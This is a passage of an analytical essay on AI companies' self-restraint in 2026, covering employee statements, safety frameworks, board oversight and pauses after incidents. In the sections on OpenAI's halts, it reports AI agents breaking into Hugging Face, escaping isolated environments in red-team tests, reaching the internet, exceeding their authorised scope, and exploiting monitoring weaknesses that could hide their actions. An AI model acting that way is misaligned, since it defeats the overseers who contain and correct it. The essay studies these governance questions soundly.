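| Google | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares are rough. LinkedIn counts depend on people keeping their profiles up to date, and the signatories include recruiters and salespeople as well as researchers. The Google staff figure seems to cover only its AI division, Google DeepMind, but people from other parts of Google signed too, so the true share at DeepMind is probably lower than 1.9 per cent. Staff who did not sign were not necessarily opposed, since many may not have heard about the statement in its first day.

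Signing was easier at some companies than others. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped to shape the wording. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta declined to comment and Google had not responded to a request for comment. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival companies' talk about AI was full of doom. An Anthropic employee who signed in 2026 was agreeing with her managers, unlike the Google employees who protested in 2018. Even so, nearly a quarter of the first signatories withheld their names. Some may have feared their employer, and others may only have wanted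 to avoid abuse from strangers.

Signatories also disagreed about what they were asking for. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer, a Google researcher, thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good but prefers a plan to a panicked response. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, valued the statement mainly for creating common knowledge. An engineer who privately wants coordination may say nothing because she thinks she is alone, and a long list of names shows her that others agree, even if nobody in the US government reads it.

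### How much the signatories should have asked for

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, welcomed the statement but thought it far too mild. In comments that Mowshowitz reprints, he compares its opening to engineers saying that a bridge could improve commutes while disagreeing over whether its chance of collapse is 2 per cent or 90 per cent. He objects that "emerging risks" could mean either today's security failures or the end of humanity, so readers may think of security failures when signatories mean the end of humanity. He also doubts that security measures and oversight would restrain a superintelligent system. He would have written that society may need the option to stop before automated research runs out of control.

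Mowshowitz agrees that Soares's wording is better but defends the choice not to use it. He argues that many people would not have signed a statement with the word "stop" in it, and that the ambiguity let people sign without agreeing on how great the danger is. Asking for preparation also avoids a dispute about whether the time to slow down has come. If that time comes, governments will not be able to negotiate and build a means of verification in a few weeks.

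This defence is persuasive about the request but less so about the missing commitment. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* quotes the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky: "It is their company. They could just stop." The charge is unfair to a junior engineer but fairer to Amodei, though he could reply that stopping alone would only hand the lead to a rival. He and the other executives could still have promised to slow down if named competitors did the same. Such a promise would have bound them only if the competitors accepted it, and it would have shown the government that the companies meant what they signed. By contrast, the members of Berg's group had already begun the pause they asked others to join.

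The economist Christian Catalini raises a second objection, that China would have no reason to wait while American companies slowed down. The signatories ask for an international effort partly because of this problem, but their request can succeed only if China wants one too. Other critics suspect large companies of seeking rules that would keep out smaller rivals. That suspicion is reasonable because OpenAI took part in the drafting, but it does not explain why hundreds of employees with no control over company strategy signed.

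Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that by late November OpenAI had published data on how well its models predict text at successive stages of progress, and had proposed that companies use this as a measure for pacing. The signatories had wanted a common measure, among other tools, and Schulman had hoped that companies would begin such work without waiting for the government. OpenAI's proposal offers a way to track the speed of progress, but nobody has yet agreed on how to slow it.

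### Leaving, staying and being dismissed

Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and Jasmine Wang of OpenAI signed *Pacing the Frontier*, but by October they had taken different courses of action. Coxon, a 27-year-old who worked on the first stage of training new models, announced on 8 September that he was leaving the industry. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. He stayed because he believed the company was trying its best.

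Coxon had little inside information to reveal. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but feared what the pressure to race would do later. He left after four months, two months short of qualifying for any shares, and giving up that money made his warning more credible. Like Rotblat, he could withhold only his own work, but his posts drew more than 125 million views.

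*Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and promised a bill to pause AI development. Four days after the resignation, Amodei published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) describes the essay as part of a growing movement. Coxon may have hastened it, but the timing is weak evidence of that, because Amodei had signed the July statement before Coxon resigned and had other reasons to write.

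Anthropic did not visibly slow down. Its shares began trading on 19 November, and it closed the day worth about $1.3 trillion. Coxon joined protesters outside its headquarters and said that Anthropic should refuse to let AI build its own successors. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that he had concluded that only political action would slow the companies. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which he had called "blood money" at Stanford ten days earlier while admitting that he liked money. After people mocked him, he promised to give the shares' value to AI safety organisations. The episode may have weakened his moral authority somewhat, but it does not affect whether he was right about the danger.

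OpenAI dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information. On 8 October, Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni published a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, urging OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside monitors. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak had been the contact for METR, the outside group investigating the Hugging Face attack. He said that a manager told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but that the manager gave no details and put nothing in writing. Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

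Hubinger did not lose his job for speaking frankly, but Wang believes she lost hers for doing so. These two cases cannot show that Anthropic tolerates criticism better than OpenAI does. Hubinger publicly gave an opinion about the future, while the dispute at OpenAI concerns what its employees told an outside investigator about a particular incident. Such disclosures are more threatening to a company and more likely to involve real secrets.

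### The people nobody writes about

Historians learn about people like Petrov because their stories are dramatic and ended well. Suppose 1,000 people object to something dangerous and 50 of them succeed. If historians write about 80 per cent of the successes and 2 per cent of the failures, they will describe 40 successes and 19 failures. A reader would conclude that two in three objectors succeed, although the real figure is one in 20.

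Individual judgement can also fail, though books about people like Petrov and Rotblat rarely include such cases. On the morning of 7 December 1941, radar operators in Hawaii reported a large group of approaching aircraft. Kermit Tyler, the inexperienced lieutenant on duty, assumed they were American bombers due that morning and told the operators not to worry. The aircraft were on their way to attack Pearl Harbor. Tyler, like Petrov, had a new detection system, an ambiguous signal and a plausible reason to think the alarm was false. At Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall acted on their consciences, as Rotblat did, but they passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. The two men made that choice for everyone, and whether it made the world safer or more dangerous is still disputed.

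A researcher can reduce this bias by choosing situations before looking at how they ended. We can learn more about Arkhipov's importance by comparing all four Soviet submarines than by retelling what happened on B-59, and we can measure Kelsey's contribution by comparing countries that did and did not approve thalidomide. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* could be studied in the same way. Their names and employers are public and the outcome is not yet known, so a researcher could start recording now what each of them does over the next few years, including the hundreds who will do nothing newsworthy.

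## Decision rules in AI companies and how they have worked

Some executives who signed *Pacing the Frontier* already worked under written rules about when to hold back a model. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI policy research group GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

### Who decides

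Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Its own specialists assess the dangers of its models and write the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to train or release. After deciding, they tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that chooses some of the directors.

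If Anthropic's executives want to go ahead largely because other companies' models already pose similar risks, the board and the trust must both approve the report. Anthropic calls this reasoning marginal risk analysis, and it is a form of the replaceability argument. The extra approval is sensible because people running a company in a race have a strong motive to find that argument convincing.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds. According to OpenAI's announcement, a model has "High" capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability if it could open up new ones. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff makes recommendations, and "OpenAI Leadership" (the chief executive or someone he designates) accepts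 or rejects them. A board committee oversees these decisions. Peters, in *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*, reported in 2024 that the committee could delay a launch.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. If a model reaches one, the company can move to general release only after an internal governance body accepts a written case that the model is safe.

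| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assesses the risk | Internal specialists | Internal teams | Internal teams |
| Advises | Staff reviewers, and sometimes outsiders | Safety Advisory Group | Not specified |
| Decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or his delegate | An internal governance body |
| Can overrule | Board, through its general powers | Board | Not specified |
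| Must hear of it | Board and trust; at least 200 staff see the full report | Board's safety committee | Governments, in some serious cases, as an aim |

### Gaps in the written rules

Google DeepMind's framework would be the hardest to use after a disaster. It does not meet Thompson's demand for named overseers, because it refers to "an internal governance body" without naming anyone.

Anthropic names its officer's post, but the officer must interpret the policy as well as obey it. Whether the board and the trust get a vote depends on whether a comparison with rivals plays a "major role" in a decision. The policy does not assign that judgement to anyone else, so it probably falls to the officer. The policy also does not cover a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive. The officer can veto any release if both must agree, but is only an adviser if the chief executive prevails.

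Timing is another weakness. Anthropic does not write a Risk Report for each release. If it finds that a model in use inside the company poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, and it may keep using the model during that time.

None of the three frameworks lets an individual evaluator order a halt. The evaluator in the invented company could report a breach of Anthropic's policy, or try to reach OpenAI's advisory group, but she would depend on someone else to act before Thursday. The frameworks also lack a separate procedure for ending a halt, so a company that stops work in a hurry must decide who may restart it, and on what evidence, while its researchers wait.

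### The OpenAI board in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. They said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Nobody seriously disputed their authority to dismiss him, but he returned to the job within five days.

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to dismiss Altman. Many employees also had money at stake in an upcoming sale of some of their shares, which valued the company at about $86 billion. On 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

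The directors tried only to end Altman's employment, so their failure does not show that no board can stop a frontier AI company, though people often take it as proof. The law firm WilmerHale, which the new board hired to investigate, concluded that the old board had acted within its authority and had fired Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not a concern about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the departed directors, later said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, safety was part of the dispute, but the directors did not tell the staff so when it might have mattered.

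The company could have replaced a single employee who resigned that weekend, but not seven hundred, and Microsoft's offer removed most of what they stood to lose by leaving. The directors could dismiss a chief executive, but they couldn't make anyone work for his successor. A board might keep its staff if it delayed one model, which is a much smaller step than dismissing a founder, and published a failed safety test as its reason. Still, a director who wants to overrule the executives at either company has to consider who would carry out the decision.

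### Anthropic's conditional promise

According to Anthropic's own summary, earlier versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. The revision of 24 February 2026 dropped that commitment.

Anthropic's main reason was that danger to the public depends on what every developer does. If it paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It also blamed politics, and City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* quotes its complaint that governments had come to favour competitiveness and growth, while discussion of safety had made little progress at the federal level.

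The policy still contains two promises to delay, both about "highly capable" models. These are roughly models that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it stops believing that it has a significant lead.
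- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good.

Neither promise covers a close race against one careless rival, which is probably the most likely case and the one in which a pause would be most expensive. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances, and the current policy adds that it would "strongly consider" doing so, but these statements do not oblige it to pause.

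Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change in advance, but thinks the company broke promises people had relied on. He argues that companies and governments will find it harder to trust one another's commitments as a result. In a second post, he calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". GovAI is more sympathetic. It prefers honesty about constraints to a promise that a company would not keep, but fears that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules.

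Anthropic admits that the situation it describes, in which its restraint would leave the world less safe, "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise before anyone could see whether it would keep it or whether rivals would follow. But abandoning the promise in the middle of a crisis would have done more damage than abandoning it early.

The conditional form has some merit, because restraint is also conditional in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But Anthropic's second promise requires strong evidence about every serious competitor's precautions. Companies rarely share such evidence with one another, so the promise may never take effect.

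### OpenAI slows down

OpenAI made a series of decisions in the ten weeks after it disclosed, in July 2026, that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

| When | What OpenAI did | Rule it gave |
|---|---|---|
| July, straight after the incident | Paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | None |
| 7 August | Slowed work on Astra, an unreleased model | The Critical threshold in its framework |
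| August | Paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold | New internal standards for monitoring, alignment and security |
| 28 August | Started the largest run | The same standards |
| 20 September | Halted training and testing of its most capable models | None |
| Late September | Shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Its "safety standards" |

The clearest use of a written rule came on 7 August. OpenAI had found that Astra might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks with little human help. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes the company as saying it "cannot rule out" the Critical level, and notes that the assessment was preliminary. OpenAI still paused the work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. The burden of proof was on those who wanted to go ahead, as with thalidomide.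 Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required the slowdown, but that OpenAI told the White House about it voluntarily.

The two-week pause is harder to attribute to a rule. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, for the latest models it planned to release. Fortune (2026) links the pause to the Critical threshold and describes it as the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both Astra and the Hugging Face incident as reasons, and concludes that the company needs an approach that goes beyond its current framework. On that account, the pause resulted partly from the framework and partly from managers' judgement of what they had learned from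 the incident.

OpenAI has not said who ordered any of these steps or what the Safety Advisory Group recommended. The chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the vice-president for research and safety, Mia Glaese, explained the pause at the press briefing in August. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Glaese said that researchers could not proceed with their work until it met the new requirements. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, a Turkish newspaper report, says that OpenAI had put the safety department under her only in July, after its previous head left. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press reports, adds that the company dissolved its Preparedness team in August and gave the team's duties to other groups. If that is right, OpenAI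 was reorganizing the people responsible for the framework during the first weeks in which the framework slowed its work.

### Thirty minutes to prove a false alarm

The August changes gave some employees a form of stop authority. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of training runs and tests in which its more capable models use tools, and aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. If a model has probably crossed an important security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

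This reverses the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers faced, but it doesn't specify what happens if the teams disagree. If all three must agree that an alarm is false, any one of them can stop a run, but if one team can dismiss an alarm alone, the researchers who want the results can keep the run going.

IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on a later OpenAI announcement, describes a central control that cuts off a research model's further output within 35 seconds of a stop order. But on the August timetable, an agent could have carried on for nearly an hour before anyone gave that order. OpenAI seems to have noticed this delay. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that in late September OpenAI recommended alerts that can pause a run automatically as well as call someone.

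### The September halt

On 20 September a model in training exploited a mistake in the network settings and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI used the halt to test its defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out of them. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped their isolated environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, restricted access further and resumed training. It says the agents found no escape route they could easily have used while hiding from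 its monitors.

Outsiders have not confirmed that the repairs were adequate. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported that their review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Their findings do not contradict OpenAI's claim about its later tests, because the system changed between the review and those tests, but they show that a company's confidence in its own monitoring can be misplaced.

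OpenAI said nothing publicly about the restart for three weeks, which matters for any attempt to slow down together. A rival that wanted to match OpenAI's halt would have had no public sign that the halt had ended. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, OpenAI could have worked at its earlier speed for three weeks before anyone responded.

### The shelved release

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Reuters' account of the report, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, confirms that the company held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

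Those standards differ from the thresholds in the 2025 framework, which measure how much harm a model could do. A model at any level of ability may exceed its instructions. OpenAI said in September that it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. By November it required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and another before release. But OpenAI does not say who makes these determinations, only that its advisory group "may" review them.

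The decision is still the best evidence in these cases that a frontier AI company will give up a planned release for safety reasons. The company gave up more than it would have by slowing an early experiment, since it had a finished model and a release date. But outsiders cannot tell how badly the model failed, whether anyone argued for releasing it anyway, or what result would allow its release next year. A company that keeps its standard private can also relax it without outsiders noticing.

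### What the pauses cost

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic also paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks, after disclosing in late July that its own models had taken unauthorised actions. No rule required the pause, since neither of Anthropic's promises to delay applied, but the company had kept the freedom to pause at its own discretion.

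These pauses are some evidence that restraint is possible despite competition. In eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models, makes the usual argument that a company that slows down voluntarily worsens its position in the race. Both companies slowed down anyway, but their pauses probably overlapped, so neither lost as much ground to the other as it would have by pausing alone. OpenAI's August pause also didn't affect its products or most of its research.

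Stopping also protected both companies' own interests, as it does with the error budgets that Kroll and colleagues describe. An agent that attacks another firm exposes its maker to lawsuits, investigations and embarrassment, and a company that cannot contain its models may lose control of its own secrets. A model that was safe for its maker but slightly increased the chance of an epidemic would be a harder test, and no company is known to have faced it.

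OpenAI's framework also allows it to weaken its safeguards. AiNews describes a clause that lets the company adjust them if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI's remain more protective than the industry norm. If every company had such a clause, the norm could keep falling as each weakened its safeguards in response to the others while staying slightly above the norm.

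### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, an Italian report, describes the terms Anthropic agreed with METR in October. Six METR employees get access similar to that of Anthropic's risk team. Staff may share almost anything with them except users' data, legal material and details of how the company builds its models. METR will publish its views on incidents, the level of risk and the company's practices. Anthropic cannot forbid publication, but it can ask METR to remove information in predefined categories.

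This arrangement would have helped in the invented company. An embedded evaluator could have read all four pages of the report and told the committee or the public that the two-line summary left out the most important part. She would have had no power to delay the release, but her salary would not have depended on the manager.

METR has already shown some independence. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the method behind Anthropic's risk report while agreeing that the risk was low. A company can easily accept such a disagreement because it requires no change of plan. The reviewers' independence will matter more when they think a release is dangerous and the company doesn't. Reviewers also need employees to talk to them freely, and OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak may have made staff elsewhere more cautious, whatever the truth of the case.

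### The accord and the auditors

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no one can enforce it in court. It may still help a director or an employee, who can cite the accord their chief executive signed when asking to see the auditor's findings. But a committee by itself changes little. OpenAI's board already had one, and the committee's role in the decisions of August and September is unknown.

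Illinois law requires audits, which prevents companies from dropping them when they become inconvenient. How much the audits add depends on what the auditor examines. Anthropic's policy includes a review by an outside firm about once a year, covering "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The invented company would pass such a review, because its evaluator filed her report, the manager informed the committee, the committee voted, and the chief executive approved a release she had the authority to approve. An audit could have helped the people who fell ill in June only if the auditor had checked, before the release, whether the filter was good enough.

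An auditor also needs to know which rules to check, because both companies keep their legal obligations in separate documents from their main safety policies. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework covering its duties under Californian and European law, and it describes its Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond those duties. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complains, in a list that Mowshowitz reprints, that Anthropic's equivalent is weaker than its own policy and has nothing binding on models used only inside the company. There is a good reason to separate the documents, since a company that could be sued over every ambitious promise would make fewer of them. But a legal audit of the weaker document would miss the promises the public has heard most about. The auditor also has a conflict of interest if the company chooses and pays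 her, as Boeing did with the employees who checked the 737 MAX for the regulator.

None of these checks lets an outsider stop a release, but Anthropic has proposed one that would. The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* describes a draft bill, made public in October, that would let the US government block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Companies would also have to let independent evaluators review their models routinely. Critics object that the bill would override parts of state law and set a very high bar for intervention. The word "imminently" is a difficulty because an official reading in March about nine failures in 200 attempts could reasonably have called the danger serious, but might have struggled to call it imminent.

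Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on "whether its developers are willing (or required)" to hold it back. The pauses of 2026 were voluntary. Around the beginning of December, OpenAI proposed that leading developers agree on capability thresholds and prove that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. Developers would first have to show that they can monitor their models well enough. Shared thresholds could provide the evidence about competitors that Anthropic's conditional promise requires, if someone other than the companies judged the proof.

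## National and civilisational language in policy and history

AI companies' safety policies usually say who must approve a release, even if they name only a committee. Politicians and executives speaking in public are more likely to say that America must win or that humanity must choose. The first question about such a statement is whether the named actor can do what the speaker wants. A national government can sign a treaty, and its legislature can pass a law that binds the companies that lobbied against it, but nobody can sign anything on behalf of humanity.

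The nearest thing to a meeting of humanity about AI was the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Governments, companies, academics and civil society groups took part, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). They could discuss a dangerous model but had no power to stop one. In Tech Policy Press' *The Internet Had a North Star*, Elonnai Hickok of the Global Network Initiative complains that this dialogue and the series of AI summits have produced "few sustained mechanisms for collective action".

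### Humanity as an adolescent

In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) argues that humanity has gained the power to destroy itself without the wisdom to avoid it. He compares humanity to an adolescent and suggests treating it as a group agent, "comprising all of us over all time", with virtues and vices of its own. On this view, humanity is imprudent if it keeps taking extreme risks for quick benefits, even if most people are careful in their own lives.

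In a passage published by the World Economic Forum (2020), Ord concedes that "humanity is not a coherent agent", but argues that this is true of all collective agents, and that people still talk about a company's interests or a country's priorities. The comparison is limited, because companies and countries have procedures for settling their disagreements and humanity has none. Ord also allows a more modest reading, in which talking about humanity's vices is just a useful way to diagnose weaknesses and suggest remedies. That seems harmless, provided that somebody also works out who could apply the remedies.

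In *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, Sandberg (2025) argues that a civilisation can have virtues that its members lack. Science, for example, can correct errors that individual scientists are too biased to notice in their own work. He also considers the objection that humanity's behaviour follows general laws whatever anyone intends, much as the pressure of a gas does not depend on the path of any one molecule. He replies that small groups have sometimes changed the whole pattern, as the delegates at Bretton Woods did in 1944 when they designed the post-war monetary system. This is a good reason to think that individuals can matter on a very large scale, but the delegates represented governments, so the example does not show humanity making a decision as a whole. Sandberg calls humanity's current capacity for autonomy "questionable" because there is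 no authority above states.

### Who "we" are

Saying "we" can hide who did something. Many writers on climate change call the present era the Anthropocene, the age in which humans reshape the planet, and attribute it to a species that mastered fire and later burned coal. In *The geology of mankind?*, Malm and Hornborg (2014) argue that humankind as a whole neither created the fossil-fuel economy nor sustains it. By their figures, rich countries had less than a fifth of the world's people in 2008 but had produced nearly three-quarters of the carbon dioxide emitted since 1850. They call the species category "analytically flawed, as well as inimical to action", because blaming a species gives nobody a reason to challenge the people who profit. Lövbrand et al. similarly argue that research on global environmental change has concentrated on means and neglected the power relations that drive the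 damage.

The historian Dipesh Chakrabarty defended the word "species" in 2009 on the grounds that a climate crisis leaves no lifeboats for the rich. Malm and Hornborg answer that the rich will have lifeboats for some time yet, and point to how differently Hurricane Katrina affected the black and white neighbourhoods of New Orleans. Chakrabarty's argument would be stronger for a disaster that killed everyone. If advanced AI could do that, then all of humanity is in danger, including the shareholders of AI companies. But a few companies, not humanity as a whole, are building the AI, and most of the people at risk have had no part in the decision.

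### A duty to organise

Humanity may have duties even if it cannot decide anything. Virginia Held argued in 1970 that strangers can be to blame for failing to become a group. In one of her cases, three passers-by could save a man trapped in a collapsed building if they worked together, but they disagree about how, and he dies. Held thinks they are to blame for not finding a way to choose a method of rescue, though it would be unfair to blame them for failing to carry out a particular one.

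Stephanie Collins later described this as a duty each individual holds to take steps towards forming a group that could act. Bill Wringe goes further, arguing that the world's population as a whole can have an obligation without being an agent, so long as there are individuals who can act on it.

The duty requires little of most people, because one person's steps towards a world body achieve almost nothing, but it requires more of those who already have a government's attention. The AI workers who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 were arguably doing what Collins recommends, since they asked for the tools that a joint slowdown would need. This partly answers the complaint that they promised nothing themselves, although a conditional promise from the executives among them would also have helped to form the group.

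### Threats to national survival

A nation can act, so national language raises the question of who gets to act for it. The political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde addressed this in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the main statement of securitisation theory. Securitisation begins when someone with standing, usually an official, says that a danger threatens the survival of something people value and that ordinary politics is too slow to deal with it. If the audience accepts this, the government can take measures it could not otherwise justify, such as secrecy, conscription or emergency spending. Decisions also move, typically from legislators and regulators to the military and heads of government.

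Under this theory, the threat can still be real. An invasion threatens survival whatever anyone calls it. But Wæver thought governments should usually prefer to keep problems within ordinary politics, where opponents can still question the evidence. When the chief executive of the invented company says the country must win, she is trying something similar with an audience of five. If they accept it, they will tolerate the evaluator's nine failures for the sake of winning.

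Buzan and his colleagues noticed that people most readily accept claims about threats to a limited group, such as a nation. They suggested that rivalry with other groups strengthens a group's sense of "we", which humanity as a whole lacks.

### Why states seldom act for all humanity

In his doctoral thesis, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (University of Toronto, 2023), Nathan Sears asked why states have so often failed to "macrosecuritise" plausible dangers to humanity. Macrosecuritisation means treating something as a threat to a much larger group than a nation, in this case everyone. Sears argues that it requires the great powers to agree, but each of them can also describe the same danger as a threat to itself from its rivals. When the national description prevails, getting the weapon first seems the sensible response.

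His leading example is the attempt to put atomic energy under international control. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, told the United Nations that it had to choose between "the quick and the dead". His plan would have given an international authority control of dangerous nuclear work, but the United States would have kept its bombs until the system was running. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bombs first and would not give up its veto over punishments. Ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan that December, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan was never adopted, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

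The theory is plausible, but there are too few cases to separate rivalry from other explanations, such as the difficulty of inspecting Soviet territory. States have also dealt with some global dangers without using emergency language or ending their rivalries. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they agreed to cut the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, partly because manufacturers could see that substitutes were coming, whereas AI companies have no substitute for AI to sell.

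### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. Politicians and journalists began to speak of a "missile gap" that left the United States open to attack. John F. Kennedy stressed the gap in Senate speeches and then in his 1960 presidential campaign.

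President Eisenhower doubted that the Soviet Union was ahead of the United States in missiles. American U-2 spy planes had photographed parts of the Soviet Union since 1956 and found no large missile force, but they could not cover the whole country, and he did not want to reveal the flights. The intelligence services disagreed with one another, and the Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave the highest estimates. In February 1961 Kennedy's new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no missile gap, and the White House publicly denied that anyone had reached a conclusion. By September, satellite photographs had brought the official estimate down to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. Historians now put the number at about four, when the United States already had several times as many.

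Kennedy's administration kept building missiles, and by 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minutemen. McNamara said that year that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. Officials had therefore kept talking about a race after the evidence stopped supporting it, at first because the evidence was secret. It is harder to say how many of the missiles were built because of this language. The Air Force had asked for far more than 1,000 and Congress liked the programme, so much of the expansion might have happened anyway.

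### "Winning the race"

American officials have described AI in similar terms since early 2025. In January President Trump cancelled his predecessor's order on AI safety and asked for a plan to secure America's "global AI dominance". The plan, published in July as *Winning the Race*, compared the AI race to the space race. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* reports that current and former White House insiders saw losing the lead to China as a bigger danger than losing control of AI. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's instruction to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend. Hegseth's instruction is close to a textbook case of securitisation, because it treats an engineering fault as a risk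 to accept for the sake of national defence.

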